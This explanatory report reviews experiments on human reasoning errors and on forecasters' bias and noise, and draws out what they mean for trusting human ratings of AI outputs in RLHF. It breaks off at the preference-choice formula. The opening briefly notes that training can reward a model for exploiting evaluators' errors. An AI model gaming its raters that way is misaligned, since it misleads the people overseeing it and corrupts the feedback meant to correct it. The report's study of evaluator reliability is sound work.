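# Rationality gaps in human judgement and what they mean for trusting human feedback on AI outputs

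## Laboratory experiments on human reasoning: how large the gap is

A rationality gap is the difference between the judgement a person gives and the one an ideal reasoner would give on the same question with the same evidence. An ideal reasoner draws every correct inference from the evidence available and chooses consistently. The gap matters for AI because developers train and check their systems partly by asking people which outputs are better, and training can reward a model for exploiting people's errors.

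Since the 1960s, psychologists, and later economists, have given people problems whose right answers follow from the rules of probability or logic, and have recorded how far people's answers are from the right ones. This distance is the most measurable form of the rationality gap. Each problem states all the evidence, so the participant has the same information as an ideal reasoner would. Most participants are students or online workers, and most problems take a few minutes.

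### Belief updating

Ward Edwards, who began this line of research, gave the example that is still standard. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and a second urn holds the reverse. The experimenter picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. Most people put the probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the correct figure is 97%.

Bayes' theorem supplies the standard. It starts from the prior odds, meaning how much likelier one hypothesis was than the other before the evidence came in. It multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under the one hypothesis than under the other. The result is the posterior odds. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed about half a century of experiments and described people's departures from the theorem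 with an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log(posterior odds) = c × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(prior odds)

An ideal reasoner has c = d = 1. If c is below 1, the person infers too little from the new evidence, which Benjamin calls underinference. If d is below 1, the person gives too little weight to what was known beforehand, which is base-rate neglect. In Edwards's example the two urns are equally likely at the start, so the prior term is zero and the answer depends only on c and the evidence. An answer of 70% implies c = 0.25, and an answer of 80% implies c = 0.41.

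Suppose an evaluator, a person who checks AI outputs, knows that 10% of a model's answers on some subject are wrong. In one answer she notices a warning sign that is four times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The prior odds that the answer is wrong are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If her c and d were both 0.5, she would in effect take square roots, using 2 for the evidence and 1/3 for the prior odds. Their product is 2 to 3, or 40%. She is too suspicious even though she underweights the evidence, because she also underweights the base rate, which is the stronger of the two in this problem.

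The values 0.5 and 0.5 are only illustrative. Benjamin estimated c and d by pooling 16 papers in which participants saw all the evidence at once. On average, c was 0.20 and d was 0.60. In the experiments that paid people for accuracy, c averaged 0.38 and d averaged 0.43. In eight further papers, participants saw the evidence piece by piece and gave a new judgement each time. In those papers, c averaged 0.53 and d averaged 0.88, though c ranged from 0.25 to 1.23 across single papers. The table applies these averages to the evaluator's problem.

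| Case | c | d | Judged probability that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| Illustration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Evidence all at once | 0.20 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Evidence all at once, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 | 40% |
| Evidence piece by piece | 0.53 | 0.88 | 23% |

The last column is something of a stretch, since Benjamin treats c and d as descriptions of behaviour in particular problems, not as constants of the mind. But its spread illustrates that when the evidence and the base rate point in opposite directions, the net error can fall on either side of the truth, because underweighting one partly cancels underweighting the other. Knowing only that people underweight both is therefore not enough to predict whether a given evaluator will be too harsh or too lenient.

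The size of c also depends on the problem. With a single piece of evidence the average c was 0.70 (0.86 with payment), so people are not far off, but they do worse as the amount of evidence grows, which matters for anyone who has to weigh a lot of material. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this with two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third. After a draw of four *a*'s and two *b*'s, the median participant was 68% sure of the first deck, when the right answer was 80%. After forty *a*'s and twenty *b*'s, the median was 70%, when the right answer was 99.9999%. Participants seemed to look at the proportion of *a*'s and ignore how many cards they had seen. Later work by Dale Griffin and Tversky found a less extreme effect. Sample size did count, but it had less than half the weight of the proportion when the two should have counted equally,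 and Benjamin's pooled data show the same pattern.

People can read too much into evidence when two hypotheses predict nearly the same thing, which is an exception to underinference. Griffin and Tversky asked participants to tell a source that gives a certain signal 60% of the time from one that gives it 50% of the time. In one such problem, the median answer was 85%, while the correct answer was 80%. When the sources instead gave the signal 60% and 25% of the time, the median answer for the same signals was 90%, while the correct answer was 99.9%.

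Practice has limited benefits. Martin and Gettys told participants the correct probability after each of 200 problems and detected no learning, except possibly at the very beginning. Donnell and DuCharme eliminated underinference this way, mostly within ten problems, but their trained participants then gave answers that were too extreme on a new problem that untrained people tend to get right. Like Donnell and DuCharme, Benjamin interprets this to mean that participants had learned to report more extreme numbers without getting better at drawing inferences. Averages also obscure large differences between people. In several experiments, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer at all when a new signal arrived.

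### The Linda problem and the dispute over frequencies

The best-known error in this literature, the conjunction fallacy, involves no arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and bright, and had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked people to rank statements about her by probability, and 85% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by representativeness, meaning how well a description fits their picture of a type, and Linda fits the picture of a feminist far better than that of a bank teller.

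Critics soon objected that, with both statements on the page, a reader may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make the popular ranking sensible. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the error rate fell from 85% to 57%. They also ran a version, described by Collins in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, in which each person ranked five statements that included only one of the two, so there was no contrast to suggest the critics' reading. The feminist bank teller was still ranked as more probable, with a mean rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the plain bank teller. The critics' reading therefore seems to explain part of the 85%, perhaps a third of it, but not the rest.

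The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer questioned whether the Linda answers were errors at all. On one respectable view, probability is how often something happens in the long run, so a single case such as Linda's job has no probability, and people who judge it break no law of probability. He also argued that people reason much better when a problem gives them counts of cases instead of percentages. Kahneman and Tversky had themselves reported in 1983 that counts help. They replied that representativeness affects judgement however the question is worded, so counts should reduce the error without eliminating it.

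Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a co-author of Gigerenzer's, then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig suspected that people read the second phrase as both groups added together, and expected the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the effect. In the results, published in 2001, that wording brought the estimate down to the level for bank tellers alone in one of the three experiments, but not in the other two.

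In a much larger replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) put the same questions to 1,032 online participants, each of whom saw a single version. The average estimate was 9.9 in 100 for bank tellers, 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists, and 19.6 with the clumsier phrase. So asking for frequencies did not remove the effect, and the ambiguity of "and" did not explain it. The study also described a second character, James, who grew up in a Bohemian family, and asked how many people like him are Republicans, or Republicans and artists. Here the conjunction correctly got the lower estimate. The error is therefore real for Linda, but Kahneman's side cannot assume that every question of this form will produce it.

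Presenting probabilities as frequencies helps more with base-rate problems. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave students in Nairobi a problem in which 1% of women of a certain age have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is about 8%, but people tend to say something far higher. On this problem and a similar one about a car accident, only 11% of answers came within five percentage points of the right figure. When the researchers gave the numbers as counts and added a diagram, the share rose to 26%, though part of that gain may be due to the diagram. Changing the presentation had a large effect, more than doubling the share of right answers, but a large gap remained, with 74% of answers to the easier version still wrong.

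### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by a change in wording alone. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the experiment that made the idea famous. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Half the participants read about lives saved, while the other half read about the same outcomes as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme. According to Data Colada, a blog on behavioural research, 72% chose the certain option when the outcomes were worded as people saved, and 22% chose it when they were worded as people dying.

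Neither choice is a mistake in itself, since caution about risk is a matter of taste. But an ideal reasoner would not let the wording decide. The error is therefore visible only when comparing groups given different wordings, or one person's answers to both.

The effect has replicated better than most findings in psychology, though at a smaller size. *To save or lose?* (2022) tested a variant of the problem on 102,830 respondents in 49 countries and found the effect in every country. The average effect corresponds to roughly 65% against 35%, compared with 72% against 22% in the original study.

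The original wording is ambiguous. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean "at least 200". Similarly, a reader could take the death version to mean "at least 400 will die", which makes the certain option look worse. If people read the options this way, the programmes differ between the two versions and it makes sense to change one's choice. Most earlier studies that spelled out both halves of each option found that the framing effect disappeared.

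DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested all 81 possible pairings of option descriptions. The effect grew, vanished or reversed depending on which halves of the options the text mentioned, so a good part of the classic result comes from what the descriptions leave out. A smaller effect remained when both options were fully described, but that comparison included only 97 people. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom chose between fully described options, and found the remaining effect again. The wording of good and bad outcomes matters by itself, but its effect is smaller than the textbook figures.

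### Overconfidence in interval estimates

Another way to measure the gap is to test how well people judge their own knowledge. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) asked 285 people to estimate facts about animals, such as how long a giant panda lives or how much a chimpanzee's brain weighs. For each estimate, participants also had to give a lower and an upper limit that would contain the truth 90% of the time. The truth fell outside these limits more than 10% of the time. The ranges were too narrow for how certain people were of them, a form of overconfidence that psychologists call overprecision.

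People do far better at judging how likely a given range is to contain the truth than at producing a range themselves. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers an explanation for both findings. It proposes that people work from a few possible values they call to mind rather than from a full probability distribution. The span between the lowest and the highest of *n* independent draws covers, on average, (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the distribution they come from. Two draws cover a third of it, five cover two thirds, and it takes nineteen to cover 90%. Somebody who bases a "90%" range on two or three values would therefore be right between a third and a half of the time, even if the values themselves were sound. When the range is already given, people can estimate its probability by the share of values coming to mind that fall inside it, and that share is right on average even with few draws.

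This is mildly good news for evaluators, whose work is more like judging a range than producing one. Repeated errors should make people less sure of themselves, but *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* cites the persistence of overprecision as a sign that this correction may be incomplete.

### Four explanations other than irrationality

A gap between people's answers and the textbook answer does not prove that people reason badly. In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West grouped the other possible explanations into four types: momentary slips, limited computing capacity, experimenters applying the wrong norm, and participants reading the task differently. Debates about these explanations had mostly focused on the majority's answer, whereas Stanovich and West studied how answers differed between individuals. They gave several hundred university students a range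 of classic tasks and compared their scores across tasks and with their results on the SAT, the American college admission test, which they used to measure cognitive ability.

Momentary slips, which are lapses of attention or memory that would not recur if the person tried again, explain only a minor part of the gap. Students' scores on several different tasks correlated with one another at between 0.25 and 0.40, and more strongly after an adjustment for measurement error. If slips had caused the errors, a student who went wrong on one task would have been no more likely than anyone else to go wrong on the next. This matters because averaging over many people removes noise (errors that scatter unpredictably) but not bias (errors that lean the same way).

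Limited capacity is a better explanation, but only a partial one. Performance on every task in the two main experiments correlated with SAT scores in the expected direction. The strongest correlation, 0.47, was for judging whether an argument is logically valid regardless of how believable its conclusion is. The correlations for statistical reasoning and the evaluation of arguments were around 0.35 to 0.38. The weakest, 0.17, was for outcome bias, which means rating a decision by how it turned out. A composite of seven tasks reached 0.55, so ability accounted for about 30% of the differences between students. These correlations are modest, and would probably be somewhat higher in a sample not made up of university students. However, some students with below-average scores solved each of the problems, so the problems did not require above-average ability. Overconfidence in one's own knowledge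 had almost no correlation with ability, so hiring cleverer evaluators would narrow some gaps a little but would not reduce overconfidence.

According to the wrong-norm explanation, the experimenter has marked a good answer as bad. Stanovich and West tested this using Slovic and Tversky's idea that people should come to accept a correct norm as they understand the problem better. On most tasks, the more able students did give the textbook answer more often. The exceptions were problems of the medical-test kind. In one, a disease affects one person in 1,000, a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, and a randomly chosen person tests positive. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that this person has the disease is just under 2%. Students who answered over 90% had higher SAT scores than those who answered under 10%, and when Stanovich and West explained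 the standard argument to participants, few moved towards accepting it.

This result doesn't seem enough to show that the norm is wrong for this problem, because the person is picked at random and nothing else is known about them. Any answer under 10% counted as correct, so some students may have got it right by guessing, and Stanovich and West doubted that those who got it right were reasoning in a Bayesian way. But the result means that failing such problems is poor evidence that someone reasons badly in general, and the same caution applies to the 11% success rate in Nairobi.

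Choosing a standard for judging errors is even harder when the task is a choice with no correct answer to check against. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods that economists use to tell a mistaken choice from an unusual preference: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is plainly an error. The methods flagged different choices between risky options as mistaken. Much of the feedback people give when they compare two AI answers is similar, since it mixes judgements about facts with personal preference.

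If the popular answer to the Linda problem came from a subtler grasp of what the question implies, abler students should be more likely to give it. Stanovich and West had 150 students rank the statements about Linda, and 81% committed the fallacy. Those students scored on average 82 SAT points lower than the rest, a large difference. When each student saw both wordings of the disease problem, most answered consistently, and those who did had higher scores. On a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, ability mattered a great deal when the rule was arbitrary and hardly at all when it concerned something familiar, such as checking drinkers' ages.

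One objection is that the SAT itself rewards people for reading a question as the examiner meant it and setting aside what they would assume in ordinary conversation. A student who is good at that will look more rational on the Linda problem without necessarily being so. The data cannot rule this out. Howard Margolis argued in the 1980s that some alternative readings stray so far from the words that misreading is itself the error. Whether the evaluator misreads the question or reasons badly hardly matters to someone collecting ratings, because answering a different question from the one asked still produces a wrong label.

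### Limited resources and high stakes

Some researchers argue that people can depart from ideal reasoning and still be making the best use of limited time, memory and attention. In their view, a shortcut that is right most of the time and takes little effort may be better than a calculation that is always right but takes a lot. This family of views is called resource rationality. It includes the sampling account of overprecision, since stopping after two or three samples could be sensible when each further sample takes effort.

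If people skimp on thinking because it is not worth the effort, they should think harder and make fewer errors when a right answer pays more. Enke and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Everyone first answered questions without a bonus. Then, on a different type of task, some students could earn about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, more than a month's income for the typical participant.

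The tasks were the base-rate problems, a card-turning puzzle in arbitrary and familiar versions, an anchoring task, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

| Task | Correct at standard pay | Change at 100 times the pay, in percentage points | Largest gain the data leave open |
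|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Card puzzle, arbitrary rule | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Card puzzle, drinking-age rule | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the first of these changes is statistically significant. In the anchoring task, students made a random number from the last digit of their phone number and their year of birth, then estimated quantities such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. At standard pay, each extra point in the irrelevant number moved the estimate by about half a point, and the effect was the same when the pay was a hundred times higher.

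The students did care about the money, spending 39% longer on each question when the bonus was high. But an additional minute was associated with a rise of only about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. Enke and colleagues conclude that people usually go wrong because they lack the right way of looking at the problem, which effort does not easily supply. The bat-and-ball questions are different because people can easily check and reject the tempting answer if they make the effort. The 68 researchers and students of experimental economics who forecast the results had expected larger gains. They predicted that performance would rise by about a quarter from no pay to standard pay, and by another quarter from standard to high pay.

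Enke and colleagues count this as evidence against resource-rational accounts, and specifically against a model of anchoring by Lieder and others, which predicts that larger rewards reduce the bias. A defender could answer that if a minute of thought improves accuracy by one percentage point, it is rational to stop early. That is a fair defence of how the students used their time, but it gives up the theory's more reassuring claim that people can be accurate whenever it matters enough.

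However, in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, people who could earn small sums committed the Linda error significantly less often than Tversky and Kahneman's participants had. Discussion had a larger effect than money. The error rate fell dramatically when participants could talk the problem over with others, and it fell further in groups of three than in pairs.

### From puzzles to the rating of AI outputs

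Researchers choose problems for these experiments because intuition fails on them, so the error rates are not estimates of how often people go wrong in general. There is no sound way to convert an 85% error rate on the Linda problem into the share of AI answers that an evaluator will misjudge.

Evaluating AI outputs is also different work from solving a laboratory puzzle. The evidence in a puzzle is given in numbers, but an evaluator who compares two explanations of a tax rule has to find the evidence in the text, decide how much weight to give it, and often make up for knowledge she lacks. Errors from missing knowledge are not failures of reasoning, since even an ideal reasoner can only use the evidence available. An evaluator also has some advantages. She may be able to look things up or run the code, and she often sees two answers side by side. In the disease problem, most people became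 consistent when they saw both versions.

The pattern of errors does carry over, and above all the fact that people share them. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 15% chance of getting a Linda-like item right. If they vote independently, the majority will be right only about 6% of the time, and adding more voters would lower that further. If they discuss the item first, anyone who sees the point may be able to explain it to the others, which is presumably why discussion improved answers to the Linda problem so much more than payment did. A rating process that takes the majority of separate votes gives evaluators no chance to do this.

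In the urn experiments, people respond to the proportion of good signs and give too little weight to their number. An evaluator who has verified two claims out of two may therefore trust an answer about as much as one in which she has verified twenty out of twenty, although the second deserves much more trust. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, each clue is weak evidence. This is the exception to underinference, and she may be too sure of her preference. These are extrapolations from experiments with chips and cards. They can help designers of rating tasks decide where to look for problems, but only ratings of answers whose quality is known can show how large those problems are.

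## Forecasting tournaments and professional judgement: how much is bias and how much is noise

Forecasting world events is closer to an evaluator's work than drawing chips from urns, because forecasters, like evaluators, have to find and weigh the evidence themselves. Researchers can score each forecast once the event has happened or failed to happen. With enough scored forecasts, they can estimate how much of the error comes from bias (errors in the same direction across cases), noise (unpredictable scatter), and lack of information.

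### The Good Judgment Project

The largest record of this kind comes from tournaments that the research branch of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities, and the Good Judgment Project won every year. Its thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions on topics from the Syrian civil war to Arctic sea ice. On 1 September 2011, for example, the project asked whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year, which did not happen.

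The tournament used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome of the Serbia question was 0, so a forecast of 30% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 80% scores 0.64. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

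*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* describes three ways the project tried to improve forecasts: training, teaming and tracking. Training was a tutorial on probability that taught people to consider how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence and base-rate neglect. Teaming put people in online groups where they could debate each other's forecasts, though each person still gave their own. The project assigned people to these two conditions at random. For tracking, it followed everyone's scores and, at the end of each year, named the top 2% "superforecasters", who could then work together in elite teams. The effect of tracking therefore combines the selection of good forecasters with the benefit they got from working together.

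*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants in the first two years, describes the volunteers as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. It also found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so the best scores were not just luck.

### The Bias-Information-Noise model

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model built to find out why the three interventions worked. It explains the model's components with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The table adds each kind of forecaster's expected Brier score.

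| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | always 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Also learns the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Learns the first toss, but thinks heads comes up 60% of the time (bias) | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first toss (noise) | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.250 |

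The noisy forecaster is right on average, but she does worse than someone who knows nothing about the tosses. Her forecasts vary as much as the informed forecaster's, but the variation is unrelated to the outcomes.

For real events, the model imagines a total, Z\*, of everything that pushes towards the event or away from it. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of this total, Z, and the model defines the three components by comparing the two:

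bias = average of Z − average of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Because Z\* has a variance of 1, information runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. The forecaster turns her reading into a probability, Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

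This last step assumes that the forecaster is unaware of her own bias and noise. If she knew how noisy she was, she would make her forecasts less extreme, and no statistical method could then distinguish them from those of a noise-free forecaster who knew less.

A single forecast is not enough to separate bias, information and noise. A 70% forecast of a Clinton victory in 2016, for example, could have been biased, noisy or sound. Over many events, bias shows up as forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Information shows up as higher forecasts for the events that happen than for those that don't, and noise is the spread left over. Satopää and colleagues used Bayesian statistics to fit the model to two groups at a time, such as trained and untrained forecasters. They then replaced one group's values with the other's, one component at a time, and recorded how the expected Brier score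 changed. Because the result depends on the order of replacement, they averaged over all six possible orders.

### Where the improvements came from

The analysis covers yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days and uses the forecasts that stood 30 days before the answer was known. Satopää and colleagues recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The last three columns give each component's contribution as a percentage of the first group's expected score.

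| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained and trained teams | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained individuals and teams | 0.22, 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained individuals and teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
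| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction made the largest contribution in every comparison, accounting for more than 80% of the gain from training and roughly half of the gain from teaming and tracking. The training result is surprising because the project designed the tutorial to correct biases, and it hardly changed them. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the tutorial made people's forecasts less erratic by giving them a finer sense of what probabilities mean, for instance that 95% implies odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1.

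Bias was still substantial. Change occurred in only about 19% of cases, and every group except the superforecasters tended to expect it too often. Someone who knew that figure and answered 19% to every question would have scored about 0.15, better than the average person working alone, with or without training. According to the model, removing all noise would cut the error by about half, and removing all bias by roughly a quarter to a third in most groups.

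Averaging enough people's judgements would not necessarily halve the error, because the model counts any variation unrelated to outcomes as noise, even if everyone shares it. If false rumours mislead all forecasters in one direction about one election and in the other direction about the next, the model counts this as noise, but averaging the forecasts for either election would not help. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, whereas a psychologist would usually call it a bias. "Bias" here means only a general tendency to expect too much change or too little.

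The model might also misclassify some systematic error as noise because it fits the data imperfectly. Satopää and colleagues tested it on simulated data and in a small experiment where people predicted the moves of programmed players in a game. When they gave people more information or deliberately distorted what people saw, the model attributed the effect to the right component. But its published estimates imply expected scores of about 0.25 for the untrained individuals in the last row and 0.13 for superforecasters, which are both higher than the actual tournament scores of 0.19 and 0.08. The difference between the groups is about right. The ranking of the three components is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

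### What averaging does and does not remove

The same team then applied the model to methods of combining forecasts. *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2023) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals, averaging improved the expected Brier score by 0.05. Noise reduction improved it by 0.07, but added bias and lost information worsened it by 0.02.

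The added bias comes from the probability scale, which stops at 0% and 100%. Errors in a forecast near either end can only go far in one direction, so they pull the average towards 50%. Using larger crowds did not remove this bias. Taking the median removed most of it, as did averaging on a scale without limits and converting the result back to a probability.

A deeper problem is that averaging loses information, because it treats all disagreement as error and cannot combine what different people know. Suppose that in the coin game one forecaster sees that the first toss is heads, and another sees that the second is heads. Each says 50%, so their average is also 50%, although together they know that both tosses are heads.

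More complex methods do better. One Bayesian method estimates how much of the disagreement comes from noise and how much from different knowledge, then moves the combined forecast further from 50% when people appear to hold separate evidence. It reduced bias and noise and extracted more information, with about half of the gain coming from less noise. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast, also improved all three components. The Bayesian method lost its advantage over good averaging when most of the crowd had worked in the same team, because people who have shared what they know disagree mainly because of noise.

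The right way to combine ratings of AI outputs depends on why evaluators disagree. If one evaluator rejects an answer because she spotted an error in the code, averaging her rating with four careless approvals gives the most valuable judgement only a fifth of the weight.

### Professional judgement

Professionals who do the same job in the same organisation can also disagree a great deal. A noise audit measures this by giving several of them identical cases and comparing their answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in *Noise* (2021). Underwriters set premiums for the same cases independently, and the median difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55% of their average, as when one asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700. Among the company's claims adjusters, the median difference was 43%. Most of the company's executives had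 expected a difference of about 10%.

This kind of audit can be done without knowing the correct answer, which makes it easy to apply to people who rate AI outputs. For the same reason, it cannot detect an error that everybody makes. If every underwriter charged twice the proper premium, the audit would show no disagreement.

When predictions can be checked against a known answer, simple statistical rules often do at least as well as experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, comparing professionals who weighed the evidence in their heads with formulas or tables that combined it mechanically. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals in 6% to 16%.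 The two were close in the rest, which suggests that the professionals' judgement seldom added much.

Part of the reason is probably consistency, since a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that a simple formula fitted to clinicians' own judgements of test results was generally more accurate than the clinicians. It copied how they weighed the evidence but left out their day-to-day variation. Developers fit a reward model to human ratings and then use it to score outputs during training. Like Goldberg's formula, it may be less noisy than the evaluators it learned from, but it cannot remove a bias they share.

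### The best human forecasters and AI in 2026

AI systems have now caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier paper, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, still had superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead on ForecastBench, the institute's continually updated test. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

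The comparison is weaker because the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions, even though the original project had shown that teams do better. It adds that some AI systems may be relying on the market prices they are shown. *The Copier Line*, an analysis from August 2026, gives some support to the point about market prices. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none demonstrably beat it.

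Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid most of these problems, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the site's ten professional forecasters could read and discuss each other's forecasts, while the AI systems could not see the professionals' forecasts. The score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026) reports a latest average of −0.26 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a difference of about 0.3% that is far from statistically significant. People still took the top four individual places.

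In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and that a four-month contest cannot test forecasts over several years. Experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

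Few evaluators of AI outputs are superforecasters. If the best human forecasters are only as accurate as AI, an ordinary evaluator who disagrees with a leading system about a probability should not assume that the system is wrong.

### Gaps in reasoning and gaps in information

To measure only the errors in a forecaster's reasoning, we can hold her information fixed and remove her bias and noise, since missing evidence is not a failure of reasoning. When we do this by putting the published estimates from the Good Judgment Project into Satopää and colleagues' formula, the expected score of untrained individuals falls from about 0.25 to 0.13. A little under half of their error therefore comes from how they use what they know. For superforecasters, the score falls by about a quarter, from 0.13 to 0.10. On these figures, an ideal reasoner who knew no more than the untrained volunteers would do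 about as well as the superforecasters.

The two gaps are harder to separate than this calculation suggests. The model measures the information that a forecaster's judgement reflects, which may be less than the information she had. If she reads an important report but misses its significance, the model counts this as a lack of information, even though her reasoning failed.

The dispute about AI involves the same distinction. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters argued that on many questions about weather, sport and finance, AI owes its advantage to data access rather than judgement. Metaculus has some evidence that reasoning also matters. It ran eight AI models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version did better for all eight. When it gave a single model different search tools, no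 tool was clearly better than the rest. These tests compared AI systems only with each other, so they don't show how much of AI's progress against people comes from better reasoning.

The two gaps need different remedies. An evaluator who accepts a wrong answer about a drug interaction because she has never studied pharmacology may only need a reference work. More documents will not help if she has the reference open and still prefers the more confident answer.

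### Judging without feedback

Unlike forecasters, evaluators of AI outputs usually do not find out whether they were right. For example, an evaluator may choose one of two summaries of a long report and move on to the next pair without ever learning that the summary she chose left out the main finding.

It is hard to say how much the forecasters learned from their results. In laboratory experiments on belief updating, people who saw the correct answer after every problem improved little. But without known outcomes, the Good Judgment Project could not have identified its top 2% of forecasters, and nobody could have estimated the bias of the rest. Proposals to find or train "superjudges" for AI outputs likewise need answers whose quality is already known. Where nobody can check the answers, a developer can still measure how much its evaluators disagree, but it cannot infer from their agreement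 that they are right.

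## Mathematical models of learning from a fallible evaluator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI against a reward model fitted to human ratings. The ratings are usually choices between two outputs, so the developer can infer quality only by assuming something about how people choose. Expressing these assumptions mathematically helps predict which human errors will disappear as more ratings come in and which will end up in the trained model.

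### The choice formula

Most RLHF relies on a version of this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

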